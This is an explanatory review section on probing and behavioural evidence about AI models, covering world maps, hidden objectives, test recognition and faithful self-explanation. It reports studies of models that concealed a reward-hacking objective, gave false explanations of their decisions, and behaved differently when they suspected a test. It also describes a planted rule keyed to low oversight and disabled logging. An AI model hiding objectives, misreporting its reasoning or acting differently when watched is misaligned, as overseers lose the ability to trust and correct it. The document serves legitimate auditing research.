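Researchers have studied several claims about AI models by examining both the models' internal activity and their behaviour. This section covers four: that a model has a map of its domain, that it has a hidden objective, that it recognises when someone is testing it, and that it describes its own reasoning accurately. The two kinds of evidence sometimes agree, but in other cases their disagreement is the most useful result.

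### An internal map of the domain

Some of the best evidence for internal maps comes from Othello-GPT, the small model trained only on lists of moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one version on 20 million random games. Its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. For another version, they left out every game that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That version still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, which rules out simple memorisation.

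Making legal moves doesn't by itself show that a model keeps track of the board, because it might rely on many separate rules of thumb. Probes read the board far more accurately from Othello-GPT's activity than from an untrained network's, where they were wrong about 25% of the time. But these probes were small neural networks, so *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that they may have computed the board themselves.

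The best answer to this objection is that changing how the model's activity represents a square also changes the moves the model predicts. Li and colleagues compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the alteration and 2.68 without it. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A model that had only learned which moves tend to follow which would have little basis for predicting moves on those boards.

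*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) weakened the rival explanation further. A linear probe, which can compute very little, read the board accurately once it labelled discs "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. These labels depend on whose turn it is, so a disc that stays black switches labels every turn. The legal moves, the probes and the alterations confirm that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to choose legal moves.

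Comparing probes is not a substitute for altering the activity. *MetaOthello* (2026) used a probe for the classic game to alter the model's activity on boards from a variant called DelFlank. This steered the model about as accurately as the variant's own probe, although the two probes were only moderately similar. Comparing only the probes might have suggested that the model used different maps for the two games.

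Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a stronger claim, that a model also relies on its map when it learns something new. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on the planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for). Then they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

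F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The model's force predictions were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described them, they found a different one in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. Three of the five formulas left out distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time, so the search could find it. The test resembles Whewell's, because force is a new kind of fact for a model trained only on positions.

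Vafa and colleagues tested Othello models in a similar way. They assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random, trained a model on a few examples, and looked at what it predicted for other examples. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often give different answers for lists that lead to different boards. They scored both tendencies, with 1 as a perfect score.

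| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on Othello | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Training on Othello did not improve the first score and lowered the second. The trained models tended to treat two different boards alike if both boards allowed the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the correct one.

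These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because a model can use a map to choose legal moves without relying on it for other tasks. Treating the failure as evidence against a map also requires the linking claim that a model with a map would use it when learning a new task from a few examples. That claim could be false if the new training favours a simpler feature.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, offer another explanation for the failure with orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The tokens didn't indicate which bins were close together, and the model learned this only roughly. A linear probe could recover a coordinate from its token with an R² of just 0.86. Gravitational force depends on distance, so a model that represents distances poorly will have trouble computing it.

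Liu and colleagues therefore gave their models exact positions, with some noise added during training. They also varied how many past positions a model could use. They probed the models for the force on the planet, which Newton's account requires, and for the shape of its ellipse, which Kepler's requires.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
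| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The models with long contexts predicted orbits more accurately but were less Newtonian, so a researcher who judged by behaviour alone would have preferred them. These models had a good map of a different kind, so she would also have been wrong to infer from the missing force law that they had no map.

The evidence for either map is weaker than it was for Othello-GPT, because Liu and colleagues used probes and did not alter the force or the ellipse inside the model to see whether the predictions changed. Their task was also easier than that of Vafa and colleagues, whose model had to account for different masses as well as the planet's position. Every sun in Liu and colleagues' simulations exerted the same pull, so the force per unit of mass depended only on position.

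In chess, good behaviour and successful probes can be misleading. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models. Those with the largest training sets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary games. If its errors were random, a model at 99.98% would make 75 legal moves in a row in about 98.5% of games.

Balogh and Jelasity then made the models play opponents that chose the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. For most models, at least one opponent succeeded in nearly every game. One model trained on 16 million human games seemed much more robust, since the strongest opponent succeeded in fewer than 40% of games that started from familiar openings. When games started with 60 random but legal moves, that share rose to 86%. The model had apparently learned to play legally in positions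 like those in its training data without learning the rules of chess.

Another opponent tried to make the probe misread the board. When this opponent provoked an illegal move from a model trained on a large dataset, the probe's reading of the board showed that the move was illegal in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. Information about the board was therefore present, but the model moved illegally anyway. Changes to the model's activity that would improve the probe's reading were also almost at right angles to changes that would improve the model's move.

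Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board the probe reads has no causal role in most of their models' moves. This conclusion may be too strong, because their probes read only the last layer, and a model could have finished using the board by then. Altering the represented board in earlier layers, as Li and colleagues did, would be a better test. But the results show that a highly accurate probe and nearly perfect play are not enough to confirm that a model chooses its moves using an accurate representation of the board.

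### A hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. The model was reluctant to admit this when asked, but Anthropic reports that researchers found internal features for pleasing the graders. *AuditBench* (2026) recounts that four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

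The comparison doesn't show how much internal methods contributed, because the three teams also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. All four teams examined a model that had a hidden objective, so the results don't show how often such teams would report one in a model that had none. The likelihood ratio depends as much on this false-alarm rate as on the rate of correct detection.

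In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) isolated what internal tools contribute. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model received ten facts about a car and decided whether to buy it, but the rule used only one to four of those facts. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions correctly, a third learned to give a confident but false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

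A language model acting as an auditor saw ten decisions by each model and tried to work out the rule. A second language model then used the auditor's rule to predict the other 90 decisions. Some auditors also received the model's own explanations or the output of one internal tool.

| What the auditor saw besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | Correct explanations | False explanations |
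|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model was the best method when it explained itself correctly, but made the predictions slightly worse when its explanations were false. The only internal tools that reliably helped were relevance patching and simple gradients, which estimate how strongly each fact affects the answer. Their gains were modest, but larger when the auditor had little other information. Relevance patching improved accuracy by about ten points when the auditor had only three decisions to study and no useful explanations.

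Zhong and colleagues also tried a program that had no access to the model's internal activity but assumed that the rule was a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions asked in order. With false explanations, it predicted 78.5% of decisions correctly, almost the same as relevance patching. Knowing what kind of rule to look for was therefore about as useful as the best internal tool, but an auditor of a real model would seldom know the kind of rule in advance.

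They then examined why most of the internal tools failed. Scores from relevance patching depended mainly on whether a fact was part of the hidden rule, while scores from the logit lens, which translates activity at each layer into predicted words, depended mostly on which fact it was. For example, the logit lens detected that the model had read the car's colour, but not whether colour affected the decision. Signals from the sparse autoencoder distinguished relevant facts from irrelevant ones no better than chance.

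Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which struggle with simple planted rules are unlikely to succeed in real audits. This is plausible, but rules planted through brief extra training may not resemble objectives that develop in other ways. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues found that how easy a planted behaviour is to detect depends strongly on how researchers trained it into the model. More realistic training often made it harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also notes that tools which work on planted behaviours may not work on naturally occurring ones.

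Internal and behavioural evidence seem to agree perfectly in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026). Researchers planted three objectives in each of two models: promoting a fictional dessert brand, advocating the ancient theory of epicycles, and promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The models showed each objective on relevant prompts but not on others. The researchers found features that were 5 to 22 times as active when the objective appeared, and suppressing these features reduced the behaviour from 100% to 0%.

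This shows that the features affect the behaviour, but not that they represent an objective. The researchers found them in transcripts where the model was already promoting the dessert, so a feature that only represents the dessert would pass the same test. Suppressing the features only while the model read the prompt had no effect, as one would expect if they track what the model is writing. The unrelated prompts can't rule this out, because the rate of the behaviour there was already 0% and suppression couldn't lower it.

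The agreement in these studies is convincing mainly because the researchers already knew what they had planted. With an unknown model, an auditor could look for a new situation in which a model with an objective would behave differently from one that only represents the topic. For instance, a model with the objective of promoting a dessert might mention it when a user asks for a recipe, while a model that only represents the dessert would be less likely to.

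### Recognising a test

A model that recognises safety tests might behave well only during them. This claim requires both that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use and that the distinction affects what it does.

Developers often describe such evidence in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In the September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes said it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal representations related to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

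A remark of this kind is fairly direct evidence that the model has noticed signs of a test, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model comments on 20% of the tests it recognises and 2% of those it doesn't. A comment is ten times as likely if the model has recognised the test. Silence is about 0.8 times as likely (0.80/0.98), so it is only very weak evidence against recognition.

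In one Pando scenario, a model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the prompt states how closely people are overseeing it and whether anyone is logging its actions. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the hidden rule depends on low oversight, disabled logging and high estimated risk, but the model's false explanation refers to the user's authorisation and trust score and the complexity of the request. Someone who read only the model's explanations would conclude that oversight made no difference.

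A behavioural experiment could correct this mistake by changing only the level of oversight. This is easy when the prompt states the level outright, but much harder when researchers want a test to look like ordinary use, because a more realistic prompt usually differs in many other ways.

Suppressing a representation avoids this problem because the prompt stays the same, but it creates another. The representation may stand for something broader, such as general caution, and suppressing caution would make a model misbehave more often whether or not it recognised a test. Researchers can separate these explanations by repeating the experiment on prompts from ordinary use:

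| Suppress the representation in | If it stands for "this is a test" | If it stands for general caution |
|---|---|---|
| A safety test | More misbehaviour | More misbehaviour |
| Ordinary use | Little change | More misbehaviour |

Researchers also need to know how much misbehaviour results from suppressing an irrelevant direction. One control is to shuffle the labels "test" and "ordinary use" on the training examples, find a new direction with the same procedure, and suppress that instead. If the model misbehaves nearly as often as it did with the original direction suppressed, the original result is weak evidence that recognising tests affects the model's behaviour.

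The remarks and the suppression experiments agree well enough to support the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes suspected a test and that something related to this suspicion affected its behaviour. They are weaker evidence that it behaved well because it recognised the test. Comparing its behaviour in tests it did and didn't recognise would not settle this either, because the tests a model recognises may also be those where the wrong answer is most obvious.

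### A model's account of its own reasoning

Contreras found that models' self-descriptions can be consistent and still fail to match their behaviour. Researchers can also use internal evidence to compare a model's account of its reasoning with the computation that produced its answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit exactly. If the estimate is 92, for example, and the last digit must be 5 because 6 + 9 = 15, the nearest possible answer is 95. But when they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits in columns and carrying the 1.

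Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. If so, it would describe carrying the one whether or not it did so. Its explanation would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it would have been almost no evidence about the model's method even if it had matched the internal findings. The mismatch is much more informative, because it suggests that the model produces the answer and the explanation by separate processes.

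The internal account could still be incomplete. Anthropic says its tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. Claude might also carry digits in a way that the tracing missed. However, the way of adding that Anthropic traced resembles the one other researchers found in GPT-J, which tracks a number's size and its last digit separately. Claude may also have taken the question as a request for the usual way to add, in which case its answer was sensible but not a report on its own reasoning.

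Claude's explanations of its reasoning are sometimes accurate. In one problem Anthropic describes, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and its internal features matched the steps it wrote out. Another problem required the cosine of a large number, which Claude could not easily calculate. It wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no internal sign of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

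The tracing method misses much of what a model does, so not finding the calculation is weaker evidence than seeing the model reason backward instead.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for claims about self-explanation and applies it to a case where researchers know one cause of the answer. Models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, and that option was always wrong. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, the models rarely mentioned the expert.

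| Model | Increase in choosing the expert's option | Explanations that mention the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

The explanations leave out an important cause, but behaviour alone can't show why. The process that writes the explanations may not use the information about the expert, or it may use the information without mentioning it.

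Eftekharizadeh tried three internal methods of telling these apart, each with a control to detect effects unrelated to which option the expert chose. The first was a search for a few components that carried most of the expert's influence on the explanation. The best components had 1.85 times the effect of randomly chosen ones of the same kind, less than the factor of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had required in advance.

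The second method copied activity from the stage where the model answered to the stage where it explained. This changed the explanation measure by 0.194, but copying activity from a prompt where the expert chose a different option changed it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from copying in activity of any sort, so it is weak evidence that the explanation uses information from the answer.

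The third method found a direction in the model's activity that represented the expert's choice. A linear model accounted for 94% to 97% of the relevant variation, so the information was present. Altering the activity along this direction had almost no effect on the explanation in the two Qwen models, but it had a clear effect in Llama-3.2-3B, larger than that of altering it along a random direction with similar statistical properties.

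As a control, Eftekharizadeh also shuffled the labels for the expert's choice and repeated the procedure. The resulting direction had no consistent connection with the expert's choice, but it still produced 61% to 76% of the original effect. At most, about a quarter to two-fifths of that effect was specific to the expert's choice. The result failed Eftekharizadeh's test, which required the control to produce less than half of the effect, with a margin for sampling error. Many researchers would not have run this control and would have concluded that the explanation used the information.

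A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure, but the real and shuffled directions had changed its activity by different amounts, which could explain some of the difference. All the results also share a limitation, because Eftekharizadeh kept the model's answer the same while changing the expert's choice. The expert therefore agreed with the answer in one condition and disagreed in the other, and the model might have responded to the disagreement instead of to the particular option.

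Eftekharizadeh rightly concludes only that these experiments did not establish that the explanations use the information. The models could use it in a part of the network that the experiments did not test, or in a form that a single direction cannot capture. The failed controls show that three common kinds of internal evidence can seem to support the claim when they do not. They are also a reason to run the shuffled-label control on directions that supposedly represent recognition of a test.

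Other researchers study introspection by asking models about their internal states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this approach as one of six main orientations in interpretability research. Researchers can't easily check whether a model's report is accurate, because they usually don't know the internal state themselves.

Jack Lindsey at Anthropic got around this problem in 2025 by adding the direction for a concept to a model's activity and asking whether the model noticed an unusual thought. Because he had added the concept himself, he knew what a correct report would be. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. A correct report counts only if it comes before the model has written anything about the concept, because otherwise the model could be inferring the concept from its own text. Researchers also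 need trials in which they add nothing, to measure how often a model reports a thought that isn't there.

These experiments suggest that some models have a limited and unreliable ability to report on their internal activity. The results don't make the model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 any more credible, because noticing an added concept is a different task from describing the steps of a calculation. Researchers could test that second task more directly by training copies of a model to add in different ways, without teaching them to describe the method, and checking whether each copy's explanation matches the method it uses.
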